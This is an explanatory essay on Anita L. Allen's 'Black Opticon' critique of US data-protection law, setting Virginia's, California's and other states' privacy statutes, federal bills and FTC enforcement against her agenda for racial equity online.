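# Anita L. Allen on race and US data-protection reform

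## The three harms and the agenda by which Allen judges privacy laws

Anita L. Allen is a professor of law and philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania and has written about privacy for more than thirty years. For most of that time she wrote about everybody's privacy, or women's. She turned to race in 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, when a professional association asked her for a workshop on privacy "through the lens of race." In a 2022 podcast interview, the University of Virginia School of Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 13*, she recalled realizing how unprepared she was to give it. A law school course followed, and then an essay in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, *Dismantling the "Black Opticon"*. In it, Allen (2022) argued that Americans debating privacy reform appeal to values that everyone shares and give little attention to how Black Americans fare online.

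Congress has not passed a comprehensive data-protection law. Instead, separate federal laws cover different sectors, such as medical information, school records, and, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the files that lenders, landlords and employers consult. Allen calls the result "patchy" and traces its design to ideas from the 1970s. Without a comprehensive federal law, states have written their own. At the end of 2021, weeks before Allen's essay appeared, only California, Colorado and Virginia had one. By September 2024 Bloomberg Law counted twenty, a figure cited in *Is Privacy Really a Civil Right?* (Allen and Muhawe 2025). Allen and her co-author, Christopher Muhawe, a research fellow at Penn, found none of these state laws especially strong on civil rights.

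### The Black Opticon

"Black Opticon" is Allen's name for three linked online harms to African Americans: discriminatory oversurveillance, exclusion and predation. The name plays on the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's 18th-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. For exclusion Allen borrows the scholar Didier Bigo's term "ban-opticon", and for predation she coined "con-opticon", as in con job. In each case somebody uses data about who Black people are, where they are or what they are vulnerable to, and gives them the wrong kind of attention.

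Her example of oversurveillance is Geofeedia, a company that sold location-analytics software to police departments. Twelve social-media platforms, including Twitter, Facebook and Instagram, gave it access to location data and other user information, and the American Civil Liberties Union exposed the arrangement in 2016. When protests broke out in Baltimore after Freddie Gray, a Black man, died in police custody, officers reportedly used the software, which drew on social-media posts and facial recognition, to find and arrest protesters with outstanding warrants. They concentrated the arrests in Sandtown-Winchester, the mostly Black neighborhood where police had apprehended Gray. Geofeedia went on marketing its product as a way to track Black Lives Matter protesters while the FBI was a client. The FBI was also warning of a "Black Identity Extremist" movement, a term Allen writes was loose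 enough to cover an activist who merely protested police brutality. Twitter, Facebook and Instagram cut Geofeedia off after a public backlash.

Allen sees this as a privacy problem as well as a policing problem because people posted for friends and followers, and the platforms passed the material on for a different purpose without express consent. She does not object to surveillance as such. In a February 2022 lecture, which the Penn Program on Regulation released as *Racial Equity and Data Privacy* (2022), she granted that cameras in a housing project can deter crime and help police solve it, but argued that good purposes do not settle how much surveillance residents must accept.

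Excluding Black people requires some way of identifying them, and Allen shows that this has always taken little effort. The 1951 Atlanta city directory put a "c", for colored, beside the names of people known to be Black, so a white-only business could avoid soliciting them. Today a business can use a street address or a first name for the same purpose. When Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor and former chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission, searched for her own name on Google, she saw an advertisement with a question about whether she had been arrested. A search for "Tanya Smith" brought up no such advertisement.

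The main case is Facebook, which for a time let advertisers use race to choose who saw their advertisements. Facebook then said it had built a system to catch discriminatory housing advertisements. In November 2017 journalists at ProPublica tested that claim by buying housing advertisements that excluded African American users, and others that excluded people interested in wheelchair ramps. A Facebook representative blamed a technical failure. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged the company with violating the Fair Housing Act, and Facebook's policies now forbid racial discrimination. ProPublica's test proves that the tool allowed exclusion, but not how many real landlords used it that way.

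In predation, unlike exclusion, sellers seek out Black customers but offer them bad terms. Allen lists payday loans with exploitative terms, overpriced for-profit education and magazines that never arrive. Her main case is MyLife.com, which sold background profiles of individuals and marketed them for decisions about housing, credit and jobs. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, sued the company, alleging that it used false and unverified information about people's backgrounds, including criminal histories, to lure customers into subscriptions that renewed automatically. They also alleged that it broke the Fair Credit Reporting Act by failing to check its reports for accuracy or to make sure that buyers had a lawful use for them. The court ruled for the government without trial on some claims (partial summary judgment), but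 not on the privacy claims under the credit-reporting act. According to Allen, the suit ended in an injunction and $21 million in civil penalties.

Her lecture goes further than her essay on this case. She told the audience that MyLife targeted Black people by hinting at criminal records when they had none, or only a parking ticket, and that the company "was, in fact, found responsible" under the credit-reporting act. In the essay, the allegations concern consumers in general, and the credit-reporting claims are the ones on which the government did not get summary judgment. The case is therefore solid evidence that MyLife was a predatory business, which people with weak credit or an old conviction had particular reason to fear, but weaker evidence that it preyed on people by race. For the racial pattern, Allen relies on the FTC, which has noted that fraud disproportionately affects African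 Americans, Latinos, Native Americans and immigrants.

### The African American Online Equity Agenda

From these harms Allen derives a yardstick for laws and bills, the African American Online Equity Agenda. It has five aims, which *Online Privacy Anti-Racism*, her law school's summary of the essay, gives in her own terms:

- "Racial inequality nonexacerbation": a new rule should not make things worse for African Americans. Lawmakers should ask, for instance, whether tighter limits on sharing data would do so.
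- "Racial impact neutrality": anyone drafting a rule should ask whether it will fall more heavily on some racial groups than on others.
- "Race-based discriminatory oversurveillance elimination", which answers cases like Geofeedia.
- "Race-based discriminatory exclusion reduction", which answers cases like Facebook's housing advertisements.
- "Race-based discriminatory fraud, deceit, and exploitation reduction", which answers cases like MyLife.

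Allen wants privacy law to be neutral in its results, but in the essay's abstract she also criticizes its "unduly race-neutral façade", by which she means its wording and design. A statute that never mentions race may still burden one group more than another, and she thinks lawmakers will miss this unless they look for it.

The choice between "elimination" for surveillance and "reduction" for the other harms matters less. On the University of Virginia School of Law podcast, Allen used "reduction" for all three. The phrases set a direction but no threshold, so two careful readers could grade the same statute differently.

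The aims can also conflict. If exclusion depends on knowing who is Black, a legislature might forbid anyone to collect data about race, but that ban would also make unequal impact harder to detect. Allen has opposed this idea since well before the essay. In her 2011 book *Unpopular Privacy*, she welcomed the failure of a 2003 California ballot initiative that would have stopped public institutions from collecting racial data. She thinks hiding race is largely futile and makes it harder to direct services to the groups that need them.

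### Policymaking for all and policymaking for some

Allen accepts that ordinary privacy reform helps Black Americans wherever their interests match everyone else's, but she argues that it does not help enough. She illustrates this with offline examples. Larry Nassar, a doctor at Michigan State University, abused patients under the pretense of medical examinations, and Nikita Levy, a gynecologist at Johns Hopkins, secretly filmed his patients. General privacy law already made such conduct illegal. But those laws are gender-neutral, and women are far more exposed to this kind of abuse than men are, so Allen might recommend rules written specifically for gynecological privacy. Similarly, for advertising on Facebook, she suggests a rule that names the groups most at risk of discrimination, among them African Americans, Hispanics, and elderly and disabled people, rather than a general ban on discrimination.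 She thinks naming them makes it harder to enforce the law only for people at little risk.

Allen also argues that the interests of different groups can conflict. High-tech surveillance aimed at Black men may address the majority's worry about crime while violating those men's claim to privacy. A lawmaker who thinks only of "the public" could consider that a reasonable balance. In Allen's experience, African Americans tend to fare worst in such compromises. She therefore proposes a dual approach, "policymaking for all and policymaking for some". Legislators would keep pursuing agendas for the general population, which hold coalitions together. They would also consult agendas written for particular groups and state race-based reasons for the measures meant to protect them.

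Allen's own cases give this argument uneven support. Federal officials pursued Facebook under the Fair Housing Act, which protects people of every race, and MyLife under consumer laws that apply to everyone. Public anger stopped the platforms from supplying Geofeedia. These outcomes don't show that a statute naming Black Americans would have worked faster. In the Facebook case, discrimination the law had long forbidden continued in plain view until reporters looked for it, which is as much an argument for better enforcement as for different wording. Allen partly concedes this, writing that more lawsuits under existing law could "shrink the Black Opticon", though she believes new race-conscious laws could help even more. The conflict-of-interest argument holds up better, because more enforcement won't reveal a drawback that the drafters never considered.

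### The constitutional objection

A statute that singles out Black Americans for protection would face a problem under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Courts apply strict scrutiny to government rules that classify people by race, which means that the government must show that the rule has a compelling purpose and closely fits it. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-based university admissions. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* reports that the faults the Court found included the lack of "sufficiently focused and measurable objectives" and the unavoidable use of race in a negative way.

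One difference between privacy law and university admissions helps Allen's case. A university has a fixed number of places, so a preference for one applicant takes a place from another, whereas a ban on advertisements that shut out Black renters takes nothing from white renters that they had a fair claim to. Her reasons for race-conscious law are harder to defend in court. Darby and Levy explain in *Postracial Remedies* that the Supreme Court does not consider remedying the effects of past societal discrimination a sufficient basis for race-specific remedies, and Allen appeals to that history when she speaks of undoing the trauma of slavery and segregation.

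How much of her program is at risk depends on what "race-conscious" means in practice. A statute that lists racial groups by name is the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Legislators could instead ask, before a vote, whether a neutrally worded rule would hit Black users harder, which looks safe because it classifies nobody. The difficult case is a neutrally worded law adopted in order to help Black Americans. *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* describes current doctrine as supporting both sides of this kind of question. The Court has said that institutions may not use race if neutral means would achieve diversity, which suggests that neutral means are lawful. Yet courts can also treat a neutral rule as racial discrimination when officials chose it because of its effect on a racial group. Allen's advice that policymakers spell out race-based rationales is therefore riskier than when she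 gave it, since challengers would look first for a declared racial purpose.

Pressure has since spread from racial preferences to the measurement of racial effects. According to Lin (2026) in *Race-Conscious Data*, the second Trump administration has demanded that employers stop collecting racial data, stop asking even voluntary questions about race, and abandon disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice's unequal effect can make it unlawful whatever its intent. If those demands succeed and spread beyond employment, Allen's aim of racial impact neutrality will lose the data it needs. A Supreme Court ruling on voting, *Louisiana v. Callais*, moves in the same direction. The Court held 6–3 that Louisiana's congressional map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander, and the civil-rights leader Maya Wiley responded angrily to the ruling in Tech Policy Press' *The Fight for Civil Rights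 in the Age of AI*.

Allen's essay came out sixteen months before the admissions ruling. She comes closest to responding to the ruling in the later article, where she and Muhawe call an emphasis on civil rights "politically fraught" and suggest that applying existing civil-rights laws to privacy harms might be easier than creating a new civil right to privacy. This is a modest retreat from her 2022 position. Even in 2022, though, she did not insist that a law name the people it benefits. In her lecture, she applauded a federal bill with a civil-rights office for everyone, asked whether it mentioned Black people, and answered that it could help them.

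### Strahilevitz on criminal records

Lior Strahilevitz, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that more privacy helps Black Americans, at least where it hides criminal records. In *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination*, Strahilevitz (2008) argued that employers who cannot learn about individuals rely on what they believe about groups. For example, a manager may want to avoid hiring anyone with a conviction but have no access to criminal records. Because he knows that Black men are imprisoned at higher rates than white women, he may pass over a Black man with a clean record for an equally qualified white woman. Economists call this statistical discrimination. It is illegal, but it does not require racial hatred and is hard to prove. Opening the records would let the Black applicant show that he has no conviction.

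Strahilevitz relies mainly on a 2006 study by the economists Harry Holzer, Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll, who asked employers about their most recent hire for a job that did not require a college degree. Among employers who ran criminal background checks, 24 percent had hired an African American, compared with 14.8 percent of those who did not check. The gap persisted after the economists accounted for differences in who had applied. It was also larger among employers unwilling to hire ex-offenders, as one would expect if those who did not check were using race as a stand-in for a criminal record.

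Other researchers got different answers. Keith Finlay found that putting criminal records online was associated with a fall of slightly more than 2 percent in the employment of young Black men. Shawn Bushway, using essentially the same data, found higher wages for African Americans in the states with the most accessible records. Strahilevitz reports both results and notes that Raphael later hedged his own conclusion. The dispute continues over "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about convictions early in hiring. Supporters compare these laws to protections for disabled workers, according to OnLabor's *Criminal Records Exclusion, Rational Discrimination, and Ban the Box*. Critics repeat the warning that employers will instead use race to guess who has a record.

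Allen told her interviewers that she disagrees with Strahilevitz but did not say why. She used him to illustrate a question that lawmakers must ask under her agenda, which is whether a privacy rule would leave Black people worse off. She can't consistently reject the form of his argument, because she also argued against California's racial-data initiative on the ground that concealing information would have hurt the people it was meant to protect.

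His argument also applies to less of the Black Opticon than its title suggests. He would trade privacy for less discrimination "particularly" where neither intimate nor political association is at stake, but Geofeedia's customers were tracking political protesters. Accurate records can correct a false guess, but MyLife allegedly spread false and unverified records. On Facebook, advertisers could exclude users by race outright, and publishing everyone's criminal history would not have stopped them. Strahilevitz's 2007 working paper itself identifies situations in which publishing private information would be a poor way to reduce discrimination. His objection is strongest against laws that seal criminal records or restrict background checks. The evidence on those laws is divided, and a legislator following Allen's agenda would need to know how local employers behave when they can't see the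 records.

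## Virginia's and California's privacy laws

Allen tested her agenda on Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, which passed in 2021 and took effect in January 2023. She chose Virginia over Colorado and California, which passed the first comprehensive state privacy law. Of the three states with such laws when she wrote, only Virginia had belonged to the Confederacy. In her Penn Program on Regulation lecture, she added that 21 percent of Virginians are African American, about 16 percent of the state's residents live in poverty, and only 21 percent of Black Virginians hold a college degree. She thought discriminatory decisions about credit, jobs and schooling were likely to be common there.

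The bill's sponsors also raised Allen's hopes. Cliff Hayes, its chief sponsor in the House of Delegates, is African American and once worked in public-sector information technology, and three of his co-sponsors were people of color. On the University of Virginia School of Law podcast, Allen recalled hoping that the statute would be "really great" for dismantling the Black Opticon, but she found a general consumer law. Microsoft and Amazon had endorsed it, which she said "ought to give us pause." The Future of Privacy Forum, which is partly funded by Facebook, Google and Twitter and whose board she had just joined, had endorsed it too. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) was harsher, calling the bill "an illusion of privacy". Virginia's history and the bill's Black chief sponsor did not produce a race-conscious statute, so Allen's reasons for choosing the state better explain why it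 might need one.

### What Allen credits and what she faults

The Act applies to companies that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 Virginians, or at least 25,000 if more than half of the company's revenue comes from selling data. Virginians can ask such a company to give them a copy of their data, correct it or delete it. They can also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some kinds of profiling.

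Allen credits Virginia's statute with forbidding companies to process personal data in violation of state or federal antidiscrimination law. The clause lets the attorney general treat a discriminatory use of data as a privacy violation, with a separate penalty, though it doesn't outlaw anything that was legal before. The Act also requires companies to assess, in writing, any profiling that carries a foreseeable risk of unlawful disparate impact. This comes close to Allen's aim of racial impact neutrality, except that companies need not publish their assessments and only the attorney general can demand to see them.

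Allen first criticizes the Act for exempting state and local government, nonprofits and universities, which means it doesn't limit police surveillance. Its definition of biometric data also excludes photographs and data derived from them, which facial recognition usually relies on. Allen says the technology's errors fall disproportionately on African Americans. Virginia regulates some police use of it in a separate section of the Code of Virginia on the State Police, *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*. The version effective until July 2026 allowed officers to use the technology to help identify someone they reasonably suspected of a crime. A shop that uses the same software on pictures of its customers faces fewer legal restrictions.

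The Act also lets companies target advertisements at people until they opt out, and Allen doubts that many will know how to do so or why they should. Opting out may also cost them money, because the Act generally forbids companies to retaliate against people who use their rights but lets them charge a different price to someone who has opted out. She suspects that the law is "business friendly" because companies can steer people's choices. On the podcast she compared privacy to liberties that nobody may sign away, and said she would rather "just give everybody those protections" than ask people to choose them website by website.

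Finally, only the attorney general can sue under the Act. Virginia's trial lawyers objected that this made consumers' protection depend on that office's politics. Allen grants that the lawyers wanted the fees, but she thinks they had a point, especially given Virginia's racial history. In the lecture, she called the Act overall "promising, but in certain ways, disappointing." In the essay, she called it flawed and too new to evaluate fully, but said several provisions were "on the right track" toward reducing discrimination by private businesses.

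### Race as sensitive data

A company covered by the Act needs a person's consent before it can process data revealing their racial or ethnic origin. The same rule applies to other sensitive data, including health diagnoses, religion and sexual orientation. In *Two's Company*, the lawyers Burstein and Hutnik (2021) described the consent requirement for sensitive data as new in American privacy law.

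Allen has mixed feelings about this protection. She does not want companies to use race to discriminate, but she fears that rules of this kind could obstruct affirmative action in education, employment and health services. She also finds the protection oddly weak for something supposedly so important, since people can "opt out" of it by consenting, in the statute's terms, to the use of their data.

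The worry about affirmative action mostly doesn't apply to this statute. Allen herself notes that the Act exempts educational institutions. It also excludes job applicants and employees, and health information that federal law already covers, so most of the other two fields she names also fall outside it. The consent rule is more of an obstacle for a business that wants to find out whether it treats its Black customers worse. An advertising platform, for example, can't easily test for racial skew without knowing users' race, and it may need each user's consent to use that information unless the test fits the Act's exception for internal research.

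A company that wants to discriminate can often do so without racial data. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, privacy law professor Daniel Solove (2026) points out that software can now infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. He recalls a 2012 story about the retailer Target, which worked out from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins that customers were pregnant. Race is even easier to infer, since a street address can be enough, as Allen noted. In one study Solove cites, researchers identified people's race from their Facebook likes 95 percent of the time.

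Legislators must decide whether a ZIP code counts as racial data because someone could infer race from it. If it does, nearly everything counts, and companies would need consent for the most routine uses of an address. If it does not, the rule restrains a company that openly records race, perhaps to check its own fairness, but misses one that sorts customers by neighborhood. Virginia's definition covers data that "reveals" racial origin, which leaves the status of ZIP codes unclear. Inference also weakens consent, because a person who agrees to share her shopping history does not know what a company will learn from it. Both points support Allen's case against relying on individual choice. They also suggest that a law aimed at discriminatory uses of data would do more for Black consumers than a longer list of sensitive categories.

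### The 2026 ban on selling location data

Virginia has since moved a little toward the kind of rule Allen prefers. In April 2026, Governor Abigail Spanberger signed a bill that forbids companies to sell precise location data from July 1, even with the person's consent. According to Proskauer's *Virginia Expands VCDPA with Ban on Sale of Precise Consumer Geolocation Data* (2026), the ban replaces an approach that let companies handle such data if the person consented.

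*Virginia Governor Signs Bill Banning Sale of Precise Location Data* (EPIC, 2026) reports that the bill passed both chambers unanimously. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is an advocacy group whose board Allen used to chair. It testified on the bill and urged the governor to sign it. The advertising industry opposed the bill, according to *Virginia Latest State To Ban Precise Location Data Sales* (Grande, 2026).

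Virginia's ban has a large gap. Hunton's *Virginia Bans Sale of Geolocation Data* (2026) notes that the state counts only an exchange for money as a sale, whereas Maryland and Oregon, which banned such sales earlier, also count exchanges for other things of value. Mondaq's *Virginia Bans Sale of Precise Geolocation Data* gives the example of an app developer who gives a broker its users' locations in return for free software tools or analytics, which Virginia would not count as a sale.

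Even so, the amendment does more to address oversurveillance than anything in the original Act, and it doesn't mention race. That counts against Allen's doubts about general privacy reform, though it fits her dual approach, which also allows laws made for everyone.

### One consumer and three harms

Under the Act, a Black woman in Richmond has to take her request to the company first. According to the Virginia Attorney General's *The Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act*, a consumer guide current as of July 2026, the company has 45 days to answer and can extend that by another 45. If it refuses, she can appeal to the company, which has 60 days to decide. If it denies the appeal, she can complain to the attorney general, who can notify the company of a violation. The company then has 30 days to fix the violation. The attorney general can sue only if it fails to do so, for up to $7,500 per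 violation, and the penalty goes to the state rather than to her.

Suppose the police buy phone-location records from a data broker to see who attended a protest, and the records include a woman's location. The Act does not bind the police, so she can't use it to request her data from them or have it deleted. It does bind the broker if the broker is large enough, and since July 2026 it has prohibited selling her precise location for money, even if she agreed to the sale. If she finds out which broker it was, she can ask what it holds about her and have that deleted, but this won't delete the copy the police have. The 30-day grace period doesn't help her either, because the broker can promise to stop selling her data but can't take back what it has sold.

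The broker may also have a defense. Adrianne Appel of Compliance Week reports that some organizations may still sell data when doing so helps prevent illegal activity, fraud or security incidents, and a company with police customers would surely make that argument. If the police track her through social-media posts, as Geofeedia's customers did, the Act may not help her at all, because it does not count information that people have made public as personal data.

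The Act helps her least when a lender tells a social network not to show a loan offer in ZIP codes where most residents are Black, including hers. The Act exempts financial institutions covered by federal financial-privacy law, which include most lenders, but not the network. If withholding the offer violates fair-lending law, the attorney general could argue that the network violated the Act's antidiscrimination clause by processing her address, and the network would answer that it was only following the lender's instructions.

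The location ban does not apply because a ZIP code is much less precise than the threshold, which the legal news site Regulatory Oversight gives as a radius of 1,750 feet. Opting out of targeted advertising won't get her the missing offer, and she doesn't know that it exists. Her better remedies are in civil-rights law. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets people sue lenders who discriminate, but it protects applicants, and she never had the chance to apply. If the loan was for a home, she could also sue under the Fair Housing Act.

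A seller might buy a list of people in Black neighborhoods with old debts or convictions and offer them a worthless service to repair their reputations. The Act does not cover a seller with only a few thousand names, but it is more likely to cover the company that supplied the list. If it does, a Black consumer on the list can have that company delete her entry and can opt out of future sales. The supplier needed her consent if the list recorded her race, but probably not if it recorded only addresses and debts.

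None of this gets her money back. To recover it, she would use an older statute, the Virginia Consumer Protection Act, which covers deceptive selling and does let a defrauded customer sue. The attorney general can enforce it too, and the Federal Trade Commission could bring its own case, as it did against MyLife.

### The case for the attorney general and the opt-out

Businesses prefer this arrangement for reasons beyond avoiding liability. Private suits can make a technical mistake ruinous. Illinois lets people sue companies that mishandle their fingerprints or face scans without proving any further injury, and in 2023 the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that claims over its employees' fingerprint scans could exceed $17 billion. The Illinois legislature reduced this kind of potential liability the following year. A single public enforcer can also apply the law consistently, and a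 period for correcting mistakes encourages companies to fix a problem rather than fight about it.

The argument for opt-outs is that a consent rule would mostly produce more consent boxes, which people click without reading. Small firms use targeted advertising to find customers they could not otherwise afford to reach. Strict consent rules might favor the largest platforms, since people are more willing to click "yes" for a service they use every day than for a company they have never heard of.

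The point about costs is persuasive for paperwork violations but much less so for discrimination, where American law has long relied on private suits. A public official has to choose among cases. Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones announced in *Attorney General Jay Jones Takes Steps to Keep Virginia’s Children Safe* that his office would fully enforce a recent amendment limiting minors' use of social media, but nothing in the Act obliges him or his successor to act as vigorously on race. Allen could accept the whole argument about consent boxes, because she distrusts opting in almost as much as opting out. If people can't manage their choices either way, the natural conclusion is a flat rule like the location ban.

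### California

Allen and Muhawe call California's law "the prime example" of a state privacy statute that is not especially strong on civil rights. The California Consumer Privacy Act's only provision on discrimination, section 1798.125, concerns retaliation. For example, a store may not refuse service to a customer because she asked it to delete her data. Section 1798.125 does not apply if the store uses her data to offer her worse terms because she is Black, but California's Unruh Civil Rights Act does. That act covers businesses generally and allows private suits.

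They also credit Virginia with opt-out rights that California lacks, covering targeted advertising, sales and profiling. This overstates Virginia's advantage. By their own account, Californians can stop the "sale or sharing" of their information, and in California's statute "sharing" means passing data along for advertising that follows people from site to site. The real difference was in profiling, and California has since narrowed that gap.

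The California Privacy Protection Agency completed regulations in 2025 that give businesses new duties from January 2027. The duties apply when a business lets software decide, without meaningful human involvement, who gets a loan, a home, a job, a school place or health care. The business must tell people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. An employer or school can sometimes refuse the opt-out, but only if its system works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. This adds to California privacy law a test of discrimination that Allen and Muhawe could not find in the statute. The regulations do not count advertising as a significant decision, so they would not cover housing advertisements like the ones on Facebook.

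California allows some private suits under section 1798.150 of its privacy act, although Allen and Muhawe write that vulnerable groups cannot bring their own suits under any of the state privacy laws. If hackers steal a person's unencrypted data because a business neglected reasonable security, she can recover her losses or statutory damages, originally $100 to $750 per incident, whichever is greater. The same section bars private suits over violations of the rest of the act. A Black Californian can therefore sue a company that let thieves take her records, but she can't use the act to sue one that used those records to keep a job advertisement from her. Allen and Muhawe's statement is correct for this second kind of suit, which is the kind that matters to their argument.

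### Stronger clauses in Maryland and Minnesota

The two authors mention Maryland among the states with antidiscrimination provisions, but judge that no state law has an "exemplary" one. Maryland's comes closest. Its Online Data Privacy Act, passed in 2024 and in effect since October 2025, forbids companies to collect, process or transfer personal data in a way that unlawfully discriminates in the equal enjoyment of goods or services, and lists race first among the protected characteristics. The clause also covers publicly available data, which Virginia's law excludes. It makes exceptions for companies that test themselves for discrimination or try to diversify their applicants or customers, which directly addresses Allen's fear about affirmative action.

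Maryland's anti-discrimination clause is limited by the word "unlawfully", which ties it to discrimination that other laws already prohibit. The state also bans the sale of sensitive data, including data about race, and lets companies collect it only when strictly necessary for something the consumer has requested. A company that wants to test itself for discrimination may therefore have little racial data to work with. Lenders are largely exempt in Maryland too, so a woman who never received a loan offer would be only slightly better protected there.

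Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, addresses the problem Allen raises more directly. It forbids processing data on the basis of actual or perceived race in ways that unlawfully discriminate in housing, employment, credit, education or public accommodations. Covering perceived race is useful when software guesses people's race from their addresses. Minnesotans can also ask why a profiling system reached a significant decision about them and, if it relied on inaccurate data, have the decision reconsidered. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, as in Virginia.

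## Bills in Congress and a stronger Federal Trade Commission

Minnesota's rule protects only Minnesotans. Mississippi, the state with the highest percentage of Black residents, has no comprehensive privacy law. Congress could protect people in both states, and in a 2022 essay Allen assessed two proposals for doing so, a new data protection agency and a privacy bureau inside the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). She and Muhawe later discussed two broader privacy bills, from 2022 and 2024. None of the four proposals became law.

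### Gillibrand's data protection agency

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the Data Protection Act in June 2021. It would have created a federal agency to oversee companies' use of personal data, with units for civil rights, research and complaints. In her Penn Program on Regulation lecture, Allen said the civil-rights office would have ensured that companies' data practices were non-discriminatory "in treatment and effect," which would have covered disparate impact. It would also have promoted practices that widen access to housing, jobs, credit, insurance and health care.

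The bill dealt most directly with exclusion. Its research unit would have measured disparate impacts, in line with Allen's aim of racial impact neutrality. She hoped the complaints unit would bring Black communities' complaints, presumably including those about scams, to the top of the federal government. The bill would have done less about oversurveillance, because the agency would have overseen the companies that trade in data rather than the police who buy it.

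Allen called the bill "remarkably equity conscious" and thought it set a high standard for future federal legislation. But it left the agency's staff to decide how much attention to give Black Americans, and she could only hope that they would address the problems of particular groups. She also expected the bill to fail, and it lapsed without a committee vote when that Congress ended in January 2023.

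Allen warned that even if Congress created the agency, it would need expertise and political will to do its job. Events at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have since shown how much an agency depends on political will. Congress created the bureau as a separate regulator after the 2008 financial crisis, with an office for fair lending, but in February 2025 its acting director told employees to stop nearly all their work.

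### The FTC and Allen's three conditions

The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and Allen considered it the most influential US privacy regulator. But she thought it had a poor record of pursuing platforms that target Black consumers. In September 2021 the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted to give the FTC $1 billion for a bureau on privacy, data security, identity theft and other data abuses. The proposal came from Representative Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, and was part of President Biden's economic package, according to Digiday's *Congress moves to give $1B to FTC to fund new bureau*.

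Allen called the plan "on point" for reducing online fraud and deception aimed at African Americans, so it mainly addresses predation. In her lecture, she said the FTC might focus on people of color if it had diverse leadership and dedicated funding, and kept communities of color a strategic priority.

Congress never approved the money. The House halved the sum before passing the package in November 2021, and a month later Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, said he would not support it. The package had already stalled by February 2022, when Allen called it a "great, new possible source of funding." The smaller law that Congress passed in August 2022 did not include a privacy bureau.

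Allen placed her hopes for the commission's leadership in Alvaro Bedoya, a Peruvian immigrant who had founded Georgetown University's Center on Privacy & Technology. The Senate confirmed him in May 2022. In UltraViolet's *Thousands Call on Federal Trade Commission*, an advocacy group celebrated that the agency finally had the votes for new data-protection rules. That August the commission took a first step toward rules on commercial surveillance and asked the public about discrimination by algorithms. In December 2023 it barred the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The commission alleged that the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and that false matches were more likely in stores in Black and Asian neighborhoods. The case supports Allen's view that commissioners who look for racial harm can find it under a general consumer law.

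President Trump dismissed Bedoya and the other Democratic commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025, leaving only Republicans. He did not cite any of the grounds for removal listed in the FTC's statute. Bedoya sued, then resigned that June. Angel (2026), a researcher at Yale's Information Society Project, writes that the surveillance rules may no longer advance and describes the administration's efforts to curtail the agency's authority.

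The priority on communities of color has fared no better. Allen had good reason to believe in it when she wrote. The FTC had published reports in 2016 and 2021 on its work against fraud in Black and Latino communities. Slaughter, as acting chair in early 2021, had made combating racism one of her themes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. She was concerned about biased algorithms, facial recognition and the use of phone locations to track protesters, which cover much of the Black Opticon.

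In January 2025 the new chair of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson, announced the end of the agency's diversity, equity and inclusion programs. His announcement dealt mostly with the FTC's own workforce. An executive order that April bears more directly on enforcement, because it required the FTC's chair and other officials to review pending cases that relied on disparate impact.

The FTC still pursues fraud. In *Remarks for Venable Ad Law Symposium*, Christopher Mufarrige (2026), who directs the FTC's consumer-protection work, described cases against fraudsters and against firms that help dishonest merchants take payments. He also said that enforcing the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act had brought consumers more than $1.5 billion. The government used the same statute against MyLife. A Black customer trapped in a subscription may therefore get her money back, even if the FTC never asks whether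 the seller targeted her because of her race.

All three of Allen's conditions have failed, which weakens protection against some harms more than others. Predation usually involves a lie or a hidden charge, which the FTC can punish without discussing race. Cases about exclusion, or about facial recognition that fails more often on Black faces, depend on commissioners who are willing to consider unequal effects. Allen foresaw this risk. She told her audience that, because of "politics, politics, politics," nobody knew whether the FTC's legal powers extended to civil-rights problems or whether its priorities would last.

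### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act

The House committee's next attempt, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, came closer to passing. Leaders of both parties introduced it in June 2022, four months after Allen's essay, so her assessment of it comes from the 2025 article with Muhawe. The bill would have given all Americans rights over their data and required companies to collect less of it.

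Its section 207, "Civil Rights and Algorithms", would have barred companies from using personal data in a way that discriminates in the equal enjoyment of goods or services, or otherwise makes it unavailable, on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. Allen and Muhawe call the section "pivotal" and stress that it would have required companies to work against algorithmic bias before anyone complained.

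Section 207 went further than Virginia's and Maryland's clauses, which cover only discrimination that other laws already prohibit. Its wording echoed the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. In 2015 the Supreme Court relied partly on that phrase when it held that the housing law covers disparate impact. A court might well have read section 207 the same way, though companies would have fought that reading.

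In the earlier example, a social network never showed a Black woman in Richmond a loan offer because of her ZIP code. Section 207 would have given her a claim against the network itself, even if she had not applied for the loan. But she would still have had to find out about the offer. To address this, the bill would have required the largest companies to assess their algorithms for harm, including unequal effects by race, and give the results to the FTC.

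She could also have sued under the bill's private right of action, which would have begun two years after enactment and covered section 207's ban on discrimination. A successful plaintiff could have won damages, an injunction and attorneys' fees in federal court. She would first have had to notify public enforcers, and a small or medium-sized business would have had a chance to fix the violation. Allen and Muhawe see the right to sue as a significant advance because agencies with limited resources have to pick which cases to bring. They also cite the Brookings Institution researchers Cameron Kerry and John Morris, who would let people sue over only some violations.

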